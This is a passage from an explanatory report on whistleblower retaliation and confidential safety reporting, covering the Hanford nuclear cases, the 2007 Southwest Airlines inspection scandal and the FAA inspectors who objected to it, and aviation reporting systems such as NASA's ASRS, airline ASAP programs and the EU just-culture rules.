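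URS conceded in court that Tamosaitis had suffered retaliation for protected activity, but blamed Bechtel. It argued that its contract required it to remove anyone Bechtel found "objectionable", and the trial judge agreed that Bechtel alone was responsible.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in November 2014. It held that an employer who punishes a worker to satisfy a customer, knowing that the customer wants to retaliate, is liable under section 211. Judge Berzon thought the word "objectionable" in the contract most naturally referred to the quality of someone's work, since it appeared alongside "incompetent" and "careless." A URS manager had also admitted that he would have resisted an order to remove a woman because of her sex, which suggested that the company could refuse some of Bechtel's demands.

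This ruling was important for any industry that relies on subcontractors. Without it, a company could avoid liability by having its client demand the dismissal, and the client could argue that it was not the worker's employer. The ruling is also consistent with the Supreme Court's later decision in *Murray* that a whistleblower doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent.

### The jury and the cost of naming the wrong company

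The court also held that Tamosaitis could have a jury. Section 211 doesn't provide for one, but the judges found that the Constitution does when workers seek money damages under the statute. URS asked a larger panel to reconsider, and the court refused in March 2015 (Fletcher, 2015, *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case*). Tamosaitis's lawyer said no appeals court had confirmed the right before. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the ruling, so a worker at the Savannah River weapons site in South Carolina can't count on a jury.

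The ruling also limited which parties Tamosaitis could sue. His first complaint to OSHA, in July 2010, named "URS, Inc.", which was not the exact name of his employer. The court forgave the mistake because the right company had known it was the target and had answered the complaint. But it dismissed DOE and the parent company, URS Corporation, because an employer must have been a named party in the Labor Department's process for a full year before a worker can sue it in federal court. Tamosaitis had added DOE in December 2010 and sued the following November, about five weeks too soon.

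The court reasoned that OSHA can't resolve a claim against a party it doesn't know about. That is fair, but on a site with several layers of contractors, a worker may not find out who ordered the removal until emails come out in litigation. The safest course is to name, in the first complaint, every company that might have been involved. Naming DOE is less useful, since sovereign immunity would probably have defeated that claim even if Tamosaitis had waited.

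### What happened to the warning

Tamosaitis also wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in July 2010. The Board's staff interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Board found that managers at DOE and the contractors were discouraging people from raising technical safety concerns, and that others had taken Tamosaitis's removal as a warning not to speak up. In June 2011 it recommended that the Secretary of Energy take personal responsibility for repairing the plant's safety culture. DOE accepted the recommendation but disputed some of the findings.

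The Board reached a public conclusion in less than a year, but OSHA still had not decided Tamosaitis's complaint after 13 months, when he gave notice that September that he was going to federal court. In 2012 DOE halted construction of the building that would house the mixing tanks, partly because questions about mixing were still unresolved.

Neither result gave him his job back. Type Investigations (2014) reported that he was fired in 2013. In August 2015, five years after his removal, AECOM, which had bought URS, agreed to pay him $4.1 million to settle the case before it reached a jury. It did not admit wrongdoing.

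Tamosaitis also used the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep a share of what it recovers. He and two others who had worked on the project alleged that the contractors had charged DOE for materials and work that did not meet nuclear quality standards. In November 2016, Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay $125 million in a settlement that did not determine whether they were liable. The Act only applies when a safety problem also involves fraud on the government, but the sums can be large enough to matter to a big contractor.

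### Inez Austin and Donna Busche

In 1990 Inez Austin, an engineer at Westinghouse Hanford, refused to approve a plan to pump liquid out of a waste tank. She feared that the ferrocyanide left behind could dry out, overheat and explode. By her account, managers then gave her a poor evaluation and suggested she see a psychologist. Like Tamosaitis, she was holding up work that the company wanted to finish. But her refusal came two years before Congress expressly extended section 211 to DOE's contractors, so it was unclear whether the law covered her.

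Donna Busche, who was in charge of nuclear safety at the waste treatment plant for URS, had much better protection. She gave evidence to the Safety Board in 2010, complained of retaliation and later sued. URS fired her in February 2014, nearly three years after the Board told DOE to repair the plant's safety culture. URS denied retaliating against her.

Busche was also one of the people who brought the fraud case. Her dismissal doesn't prove that the safety culture was still as bad as in 2010, since URS may have had another reason. But it was unlikely to persuade the remaining staff that things had changed. Millstone's owner had to satisfy the NRC before restarting a reactor, but at Hanford DOE was both the customer and the judge of whether the culture had improved.

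### GAO's review in 2016

GAO examined 87 whistleblower case files and interviewed officials at ten of DOE's largest sites. Independent reviews had found problems with how freely workers could raise concerns, but many of the contractors' own surveys made the workplace look more open than it was. Only about 5% of employees responded to some surveys, and contractor officials said some workers didn't trust that their answers would be anonymous. A low response rate may therefore be a sign of fear, though a company could mistake it for a lack of complaints.

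DOE had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 it decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before. GAO also described a contractor employee who was allegedly fired for cooperating with its auditors. Sandra Black, who had worked in an employee concerns program, attended a press conference on the GAO report, according to POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*.

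GAO made six recommendations. Its website lists four as implemented:

- **Fines:** Since January 2017, DOE's rules have made clear that it can fine contractors and subcontractors for retaliation over nuclear safety.
- **Finding cases:** DOE's enforcement staff must check Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter for possible retaliation by its contractors.
- **Concerns programs:** A 2019 order sets out when DOE may pass a worker's concern to the contractor, and DOE checks whether contractors' programs are independent.
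- **Chilled workplaces:** A 2018 policy says that workers should feel free to raise concerns, and describes in broad terms how DOE can hold contractors accountable.

DOE never fully evaluated the pilot program for contractor employees, so GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented. GAO's last recommendation, that an independent third party regularly measure whether workers feel able to speak up, is still open. DOE's assessment office has instead studied the quality of contractors' surveys and planned to publish the lessons in 2026. Better surveys would help, but contractors would still have an interest in the results of surveys they run themselves.

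The advocacy group Hanford Challenge (2016) thought GAO was relying too much on DOE to reform itself. It wanted workers to be able to seek punitive damages and to take their cases to a jury without going through the Labor Department first. Punitive damages would be a stronger deterrent if DOE refused to reimburse contractors for them. Skipping the Labor Department would have saved Tamosaitis a year, but it would also remove the cheap investigation that a worker without a lawyer depends on.

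A more recent case also raises doubts about the concerns programs. Hayley Phillips coordinated one at the waste treatment plant for a company owned by Bechtel and Amentum. The company fired her in November 2023, saying she had breached confidentiality and misled investigators. In her lawsuit, she claims that this was a pretext and that a manager had told her the company "cannot have any more" cases of alleged time card fraud. Bechtel said it does not tolerate retaliation but would not comment on the lawsuit. Whatever the court decides, concerns program staff who work for the contractor are exposed to the same pressure as the people they are supposed to protect.

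### The Oak Ridge case

Workers can also use general labor law, which protects employees who act together over working conditions. One case against United Cleanup Oak Ridge, the cleanup contractor at DOE's Oak Ridge site, began with a charge in December 2022, but government lawyers did not issue a formal complaint until June 2025, according to the National Labor Relations Board's docket, *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC* (2022).

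Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026) reported that on October 29, 2026, a judge found the contractor had unlawfully punished employees, including one who had criticized its safety reporting cards. The docket in NLRB's *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC* (2023), a related case, confirms that a judge issued a decision that day and sent the case to the Board. It doesn't show who won, so the finding rests on a single news report and is uncertain. If the report is right, the workers waited almost four years for a first ruling, and the Board can still overturn it.

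## Protecting FAA inspectors after the Southwest Airlines scandal

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on dozens of Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor who oversaw the airline's maintenance let it keep flying the planes. Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected and soon needed protection from their own agency.

AIR21 protects Southwest's mechanics but not the FAA inspectors who check their work. As federal employees, inspectors take retaliation complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can bring a case before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The law that protects them covers reports of gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and serious dangers to the public, as well as rule violations.

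### The missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. In September 2004 the FAA ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. Such an order is called an airworthiness directive, and an airline may not fly an aircraft that does not comply with it.

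Southwest discovered on March 14, 2007, that 46 aircraft were overdue for inspection, and the next day it told Douglas Gawadzinski, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the FAA requires airlines to ground such aircraft and requires its inspectors to make sure they do. Gawadzinski instead encouraged Southwest to file a formal voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. Over the next eight days the aircraft made 1,451 more flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them.

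When the airline did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five, according to the Inspector General. *FAA Proposes $10 Million Safety Fine For Southwest*, in Business Travel News, reports that the FAA counted six. Boutris also counted six and said one had several cracks, the longest three and a half inches. The FAA calculated that the 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights in violation of the directive since June 2006.

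Southwest Airlines called the problem a gap in its documentation. It said that it had reported the error voluntarily, completed over 99% of the required inspections and reinspected the aircraft within 10 days. The percentage is not very reassuring, because the missed inspections, once done, found cracks in at least five aircraft. The airline's account also doesn't explain why it kept flying the affected aircraft after March 15.

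On March 20, Southwest also told Gawadzinski that 70 aircraft were overdue for a check of the backup hydraulic system that moves the rudder. Boutris testified that these aircraft had been out of compliance for over a year and flew for 10 more days while the airline completed the checks.

### Turning disclosure into cover

Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation and fixes the cause can avoid a penalty. In return, the FAA learns about problems that its inspectors might never find. Separate programs cover individual pilots and mechanics who report their own errors.

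The law firm Shackelford lists five conditions on the immunity, and the table includes four that matter here. The condition on immediate action comes from AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023).

| Condition | What happened at Southwest |
|---|---|
| The company tells the FAA immediately, before the agency learns of the violation some other way | Met on paper: Southwest told the FAA a day after finding the lapse |
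| The violation was inadvertent | Possibly true of the missed inspections, but not of the flights after March 15 |
| The company takes immediate action to stop it | Broken: the aircraft flew for eight more days |
| The company adopts a "comprehensive fix" that prevents a repeat | Broken: Southwest violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008 |

Even the first condition looks weaker in context. Boutris told Southwest on February 26 that he would check its records for compliance with directives, and his inspection was due to start on March 15. He believes the airline searched its records because of the upcoming inspection. The FAA should want airlines to look for faults before an inspection, but here the search let Southwest avoid a penalty for a violation that an inspector might have found within days.

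The disclosure form asked whether the violation had stopped after Southwest detected it. Southwest answered "Yes", according to Boutris, although the aircraft were still flying. Gawadzinski accepted the form on March 19 and later admitted that he had let the flights continue.

He could do this alone because the program let one inspector both accept and close a disclosure, without requiring his manager to review either decision. The person handling disclosures at Southwest was a former FAA inspector who had reported to Gawadzinski and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

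"Regulatory capture" occurs when a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees. At Hanford, DOE was its contractors' customer, whereas the FAA in 2003 defined its own customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services, which in practice meant airlines more than passengers. Boutris said Southwest managers once told him they could have him removed with a phone call.

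The FAA also depended on the airline for information. Its inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, and by March 2007 they had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. Because it inspected so little, the FAA had a strong reason to welcome the airline's disclosures but could do little to verify them.

### How managers obstructed the inspectors

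Boutris described his efforts under oath at a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recorded in *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). In December 2003 he found that Southwest's records on engine directives were inconsistent. He wanted to send a formal letter of investigation, but Gawadzinski allowed only a "letter of concern", and the airline took a year to correct the records.

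In 2006 Boutris found similar faults in the records for newer 737s, and Gawadzinski again refused to let him open an investigation. In January 2007 Gawadzinski finally assigned Boutris to inspect how the airline managed directives. Two Southwest managers then asked him to take Boutris off the inspection. Boutris kept the assignment only because he complained to the office manager, Michael Mills.

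On March 22, Boutris saw a Southwest aircraft at Chicago's Midway Airport under repair for a crack in its fuselage. He learned that it had been flying with an overdue inspection and that Gawadzinski knew. He told Mills, who reported it to the regional managers and asked for an investigation.

Soon afterward, an anonymous complaint about Boutris reached the office through Gawadzinski. The FAA took Boutris off his oversight duties for five months over the complaint, which the DOT Office of Inspector General found was vague and never substantiated. Mills said Gawadzinski had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative. A Southwest director also asked the FAA to keep Boutris off the airline's property during the investigation.

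Mills also lost his post as manager. He testified that the regional office told him by phone that it wanted to keep the matter "very quiet and low key" and removed him within five days. The FAA removed Gawadzinski from the office at the same time but let him keep some oversight duties. By the hearing he was working in the office that oversees American Airlines, according to the committee's chairman, James Oberstar.

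Peters had been leading the office's own investigation until the regional managers brought in a team from other offices. That team reported on April 18, 2007, that Southwest had flown aircraft that were not airworthy and that Gawadzinski had condoned it. The FAA did not begin enforcement action against the airline until November.

In June Peters told the acting manager, Bobby Hedlund, that he was going to report unethical conduct in the office. He testified that Hedlund pointed to photographs of his family and said he would hate to see Peters jeopardize his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA, by "trying to take down a couple of losers". Hedlund may have remembered the conversation differently, but Peters already knew what had happened to Boutris and Mills.

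The airline's part in this exposes a gap in AIR21, which forbids a certificate holder from punishing its employees but doesn't clearly forbid it from asking the FAA to remove an inspector. The Inspector General found a similar case at Northwest Airlines. After the airline complained about an experienced inspector, FAA managers moved him to office duties and barred him from overseeing the airline on its premises. They also told him none of his safety concerns had merit, although some were valid.

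Airlines need some way to complain about inspectors, since some inspectors will be unfair or incompetent. But an inspector who has just reported a violation should normally stay on duty until someone outside the local office has looked into the complaint. Otherwise the airline can end an inspection by making a baseless accusation.

### How the matter reached Congress

Peters contacted the House committee's staff in July 2007, and in August he and Boutris filed disclosures with the Office of Special Counsel. Boutris said the regional managers gave him his old position back and reopened the investigation in late September, after they learned he had gone to Washington. According to Peters, the FAA refused to give the committee its internal investigation until it received an October 5 letter threatening a subpoena.

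On March 6, 2008, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine against Southwest, the largest it had ever sought, according to CBS News' *Southwest Accused Of Inspection Failures*. The hearing followed on April 3. Oberstar called the affair the most egregious safety lapse he had seen in 23 years. He also said that law enforcement was investigating a death threat.

John Mica, the committee's senior Republican, defended self-reporting and pointed out that no large airliner had suffered a fatal accident in the United States since November 2001. He thought the system lacked oversight of the people doing the checking. Peters wanted the committee to look higher up in the FAA. He testified that inspectors across the agency had told him of similar mismanagement, and that blaming Gawadzinski alone would be a mistake.

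The FAA and Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, or roughly $125 for each flight in violation and a little over $1 per passenger. NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reported that the airline could pay in three installments over about two years. The more useful part of the settlement was a list of 13 safety improvements, some of which went beyond FAA requirements. Southwest would owe another $7.5 million if it did not complete them, according to AviationPros.

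### What the FAA agreed to change

The DOT Inspector General made eight recommendations in June 2008. The table gives the FAA's replies, which the Inspector General printed with the report.

| Recommendation | FAA's reply |
|---|---|
| A second manager reviews each disclosure before the FAA accepts or closes it | Agreed; in force since May 2008 |
| Inspectors check that the airline has fixed the cause before accepting a repeat disclosure | Agreed; new guidance by May 2009 |
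| Rotate supervisory inspectors among airlines | Refused |
| For two years, former inspectors may not represent to the FAA an airline they inspected | Agreed; started writing a rule |
| Tell inspectors in writing that they serve the flying public | Agreed; a senior official would visit every region, and the FAA was still considering how best to tell all staff |
| Alert managers to overdue inspections | Agreed; quarterly alerts |
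| Create a national team to review the FAA's oversight | Agreed; regular audits |
| Create an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns | Agreed in part; offered a new internal reporting system |

The second signature closes the gap that Gawadzinski used, but how well it works depends on who signs. Mills would probably have stopped the flights if he had received the disclosure. A manager who had watched the regional office remove Mills might have hesitated.

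The FAA refused to rotate supervisors because their families would have to move. It estimated the cost at $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone, and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. But rotation would not always have required a move, because the Dallas area had separate offices for Southwest and American Airlines, as well as a general district office. The FAA moved Peters, Mills and Gawadzinski among these offices within months of the scandal. The Inspector General also suggested the cheaper alternative of looking for overly close relationships during regular audits and reassigning only the inspectors who had formed them.

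A rule that took effect in 2011 bars former FAA inspectors for two years from representing an airline they oversaw in its dealings with the agency, but the airline may still hire them for other work. The rule would have kept the former inspector from acting as Southwest's liaison, though not from advising whoever took the job. A complete ban on hiring could discourage experienced airline mechanics from joining the FAA, because it would close off a likely route back to the industry.

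Later in 2008, an outside team appointed by the Secretary of Transportation to review the FAA's approach to safety made 13 more recommendations. They covered the voluntary disclosure programs and the FAA's culture, among other subjects, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

### A safe place for inspectors to report

The main disagreement in 2008 was about where inspectors could take concerns that local managers had ignored. The FAA responded by opening the Safety Issues Report System on April 30. By June, employees had submitted 24 items, 18 of them by email to the official in charge of aviation safety, and the FAA judged 11 suitable for the system. The Inspector General called the FAA's response "unacceptable" because it added another step to an internal process that was already failing and possibly biased.

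Boutris had made a similar criticism at the hearing. He said that complaints to an existing FAA hotline went to the Administrator's desk and then back down to the regional office, which chose the investigators. He had put his name on every finding for four years. A hotline would not have helped him, because the managers knew about the problem and did not want to act on it.

Congress moved closer to the Inspector General's recommendation in 2012, when it required the FAA to have an office that investigates safety complaints from FAA and industry employees. The FAA (2023) calls it the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations and reports to Congress on its work each year. The office is still part of the FAA, but inspectors' complaints no longer have to go back to the regional managers they are accusing.

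The 2020 law that extended AIR21 to aircraft makers also added a Whistleblower Ombudsman at the FAA. The FAA describes the ombudsman as a confidential resource with whom its employees can discuss retaliation and their legal remedies. This can help an inspector who doesn't know where to file a complaint or how to keep evidence, but the ombudsman can't restore an inspector's duties, which Boutris lost for five months.

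### Southwest again, from 2018

In April 2018 an engine failed on a Southwest 737, and debris broke a window and killed a passenger. In June the Inspector General announced an audit of the FAA's oversight of the airline, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Oversight of Southwest Airlines* (2018). The audit would also examine claims that officials in the Dallas area had ignored inspectors' complaints. Travel Market Report's *DOT to Probe FAA's Supervision of Southwest Airlines* cited news reports that at least one inspector had accused his superiors of retaliating after he raised concerns about Southwest.

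The audit, published in February 2020, found that the FAA had not effectively overseen how Southwest managed its safety risks. One finding closely resembled the events of 2007. Southwest had bought 88 used 737s from foreign airlines and flown them without properly confirming that they met US standards, and the FAA had let the airline keep flying them while it did the checks. This time the supervisors knew that the airline's paperwork was incomplete, but nobody knew which aircraft, if any, were unsafe.

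Southwest rejected any suggestion that it would tolerate lower standards. In a statement to Fronteras Desk for *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*, it called the hotline complaint behind the audit unsubstantiated. But AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reported that the Department of Transportation had upheld whistleblowers' allegations about the 88 aircraft and the intimidation of inspectors. Senior FAA officials had apologized to the airline for "heavy-handed" inspectors, and the FAA was calling for an independent review of the office.

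In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff published the results of their own investigation, which drew on dozens of whistleblowers. They concluded that the FAA was still retaliating against employees who reported problems and had repeatedly let Southwest fly aircraft whose condition was unknown. The report shows that the new office and the earlier reforms had not stopped the retaliation, but it can't show how common retaliation was, because the whistleblowers were not a random sample of FAA staff.

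The FAA still sought penalties against Southwest, and in January 2020 it proposed fining the airline $3.92 million for using incorrect weight data on 21,505 flights in 2018 (FAA, 2020). But fining an airline does not penalize FAA managers who allow a problem to continue or who punish the inspector who reports it. Boutris thought the real solution was accountability inside the agency. Yet he saw the FAA promote an inspector to Gawadzinski's old job in an acting capacity, even though that inspector had known about the overdue aircraft a week before Boutris did.

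The agencies that protect federal whistleblowers have since become less independent. In early 2025 President Trump removed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a Democratic member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board then lacked a quorum for several months, so it could not decide appeals, though its judges could still make initial rulings. FAA inspectors lack the "kick-out" right that lets pipeline and railroad workers take a stalled retaliation claim to a jury in federal court after 210 days. Congress could give inspectors the same right, so that their protection would not depend entirely on officials whom the president can remove.

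## Collecting aviation safety reports without blame

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

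Laws against retaliation would not have helped much, because the United crew had nobody to accuse. Other airlines needed to hear about the crew's own mistake. Aviation has since built programs that try to make such reports routine by promising, within limits, not to punish the people who make them.

### NASA's reporting system

The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in the spring of 1975. It recognized that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA has run it since April 15, 1976. A report goes through these steps:

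1. Anyone involved in aviation can write to NASA, online or by post. The report may describe a mistake, a broken rule or simply a hazard.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the names still on it. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them.
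3. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA removes the names and alerts whoever is responsible, such as an airport or an FAA office.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the part of the form that shows the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. NASA removes other identifying details, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

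NASA removes names from the safety reports it receives, so it can't reveal them later. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. The FAA's own rules forbid it to use the reports in enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents.

The returned slip matters if the FAA hears about a violation some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions are met:

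- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

This gives people the strongest reason to report mistakes that somebody else may already have noticed. Radar records a pilot's wrong turn, but a mechanic's missed bolt can stay hidden behind a panel for years. That may partly explain why pilots sent 69% of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, while mechanics sent 260, or about 3%.

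NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot make anyone act on its alerts, but Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might misread in bad weather, and an FAA office promised to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern the wrong way round. NASA says the reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

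The database can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it.

### Joint airline programs

An airline needs details that NASA removes from reports, such as which crew took the wrong taxiway and what their training had covered. It can get them through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually a union. Each party appoints a member to a committee that reviews employees' reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the standard terms.

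The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should happen next. Consensus means that every member finds the solution acceptable, even if some would prefer a different one. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts. The committee can ask for retraining or counseling, which should stay out of the employee's personnel file, but an employee who doesn't complete it loses the protection.

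The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA may use an entire "Big Five" report as evidence, and the airline may use it for discipline. If the committee rejects a report for another reason, the FAA may use only basic facts from it, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. The airline can't use that report for discipline, but it can still punish an employee over an event it learned about independently.

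People who file reports are therefore safest when they reveal something nobody else knew. The committee can accept such a report even if it is late, but NASA's 10-day limit has no exception for mistakes that would otherwise have stayed secret.

The programs depend heavily on goodwill. The airline can refuse to fix a wider problem the committee identifies, as long as the program's database records the reason. Any party can withdraw at any time, so a labor dispute could end the protection for everyone. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. This process is still an improvement on the company disclosures at Southwest Airlines, which one FAA supervisor could accept and close with no one else involved.

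An airline can still use the FAA's voluntary disclosure program after the agency has learned of the violation from an employee's report. This rule may benefit a company that had kept quiet until then, but without it, managers would have a good reason to discourage employees from reporting.

Small companies can share a reporting program. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one for charter operators and similar companies, and its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in that program.

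### The European rules

The American programs are voluntary, but in Europe the law requires many aviation workers to report. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers pilots, air traffic controllers and people who design, build or maintain aircraft, as well as ground staff who fuel, load or de-ice them. They must report certain events that may pose a significant risk, usually to their employer, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The employer then has up to 72 hours to tell the national authority or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

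A second, voluntary system accepts reports from everyone else and on any other subject, including anything the reporter "perceives" as an actual or potential hazard. Workers don't have to identify a broken rule, so the dispute in American retaliation law over the distinction between hazards and violations doesn't arise.

If the employer's analysis finds a risk, the employer must send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, its final results within three months. It must also keep its staff informed about what it has done.

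Requiring people to report their own errors would be unfair without protection, because they would be supplying evidence against themselves. The Regulation bases that protection on just culture, under which honest errors are not punished but gross negligence is. The definition of just culture protects only acts and decisions commensurate with a person's experience and training, so a trainee and a captain who make the same mistake may deserve different treatment.

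Article 16 turns the principle into rules for employers and governments:

- **Employers** may not treat employees or contractors worse because of the information in a report. This also protects other people mentioned in it, unless they had a duty to report the event themselves and intentionally didn't.
- **Governments** may not take action over an inadvertent violation that they know about only because someone reported it, except where national criminal law provides otherwise. They also may not use the report as evidence against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.

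An employer can still punish someone for wilful misconduct. It can also punish someone who showed "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk and profoundly failed to take the care that the job evidently required, if this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. These conditions are hard to meet, and an expensive mistake isn't enough. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own employee's conduct meets them, and it may be under pressure to blame someone.

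Each company must adopt internal rules on just culture, and each country must designate a body to oversee the protections. Workers can complain to this body if someone breaks the rules, and nobody may penalize them for doing so.

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found that 11 countries had failed to designate a body to handle complaints about punishment for reporting. The Commission opened infringement cases against them, and only one had closed by November 2020. Workers in those countries were legally required to report their mistakes, but might have had nowhere to complain if their employer punished them. The Commission also could not establish whether every company had adopted its own rules to protect workers who report. In small companies, colleagues could still guess who had made an unnamed report from the events it described.

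### A controller who reported his own mistake

The Regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and a Swiss case shows how much that can matter. On March 15, 2011, two aircraft began taking off at the same time on crossing runways at Zurich Airport. One crew stopped, and nobody was hurt. The air traffic controller reported the incident voluntarily, according to ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*.

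Prosecutors charged the controller with negligently disrupting public transport. Swiss law, as quoted by the aviation blog Grams Luftfartsblogg (2019), punishes this offense with up to three years in custody if it endangers people, even through negligence. A district court acquitted him, but the prosecutors appealed, and in December 2018, more than seven years after the incident, the Zurich Superior Court convicted him. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court then cleared him. The prosecutors could not appeal again, according to *Swiss Controller Acquitted* by IFATCA, the international controllers' federation.

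His employer, Skyguide, had come to a different conclusion from the court that convicted him. In a statement reprinted in Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture*, Skyguide said that neither the internal nor the external investigation had given any grounds for disciplining him.

Two other Swiss controllers also faced prosecution over near misses that injured nobody:

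- In June 2019 the Federal Supreme Court upheld a conviction over an incident in April 2013 (VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019)). It was the first conviction of a Swiss controller to take legal effect, according to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019).
- Skyguide announced that an appeal court had reversed a conviction over an incident at Zurich in August 2012.

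Switzerland is not in the EU, although it contributes reports to the same European database, and all three incidents happened before the Regulation applied. Even if it had applied, it would not necessarily have prevented the prosecutions, because its ban on government action is subject to national criminal law.

Prosecutors have a reasonable case for keeping the power to prosecute. Passengers were in danger, and the aviation industry shouldn't decide for itself which dangerous acts are crimes. The case is strong when someone lies, as prosecutors argued the Davis-Besse engineers had. It is much weaker when someone reports an honest error that hurt nobody, because a conviction does little for the passengers and may lead other controllers to say as little as possible.

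As a compromise, countries could use their option under the Regulation to ban the use of a report as evidence against its author in criminal trials as well. Prosecutors could still use radar data and radio recordings against a controller.

### One missed check under both sets of rules

Suppose a maintenance engineer at an airline signs a form to confirm that she tightened every bolt on a panel. Two days later she realizes that she missed one. She should phone the airline immediately, since the aircraft may be flying. The table shows her position after she calls.

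| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must she file a report? | Not under these programs, though other rules may require one | Yes, within 72 hours of realizing, if the missed bolt may pose a significant risk |
| Where does it go? | The airline's joint committee, if it has one, and NASA | Her employer, which passes it to the authority |
| Can the airline punish her? | Not on the basis of a report to the committee, but it can if it learned of the lapse independently | Not on the basis of her report, unless one of the two exceptions applies |
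| Can the aviation authority punish her? | Not if the committee accepts her report | Not if it knows only from her report and the lapse was inadvertent |
| Where can she complain of retaliation? | OSHA, within 90 days | The national just culture body |

In the United States, a mechanic reporting her own mistake should send one report to her employer's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) and another to NASA. American Airlines' *Tech Ops ASAP ERC Policies and Procedure Guide* (2023) describes a committee that reviews reports from its maintenance staff, but not every employer has one, and a contractor's employees are protected only if their employer's contract with the airline provides for it. The NASA report is a backup in case the committee rejects the first. Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics* points out that the NASA report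 can spare her a penalty but not a finding of violation in her FAA file. It also doesn't prevent the airline from disciplining her.

If an airline fires an employee for reporting her own mistake, her AIR21 claim may fail because the mistake was hers. The European rule protects her better, because it forbids the employer to punish her on the basis of the information she gave. However, she has to rely on the national body to take her side, and she would break the law by not reporting the mistake.

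Her position would be much worse if she had noticed the missed bolt before signing and signed anyway because her shift was ending. The American committee would reject her report because she had intentionally falsified a record, NASA's waiver would not apply, and a European employer could treat the signing as wilful misconduct. She would then have a strong reason to tell nobody, even though the loose bolt would be just as dangerous.

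### Many reports, weak sanctions

The European database received 291,458 reports in 2019. In 2023 NASA received more than 1,600 reports for every aviation retaliation complaint that OSHA docketed that fiscal year. The comparison is crude, because reporting to NASA is quick and carries little risk, while people generally file a retaliation complaint only after something has gone badly wrong at work. But it shows that most of what the aviation industry learns from its workers comes from outside retaliation law.

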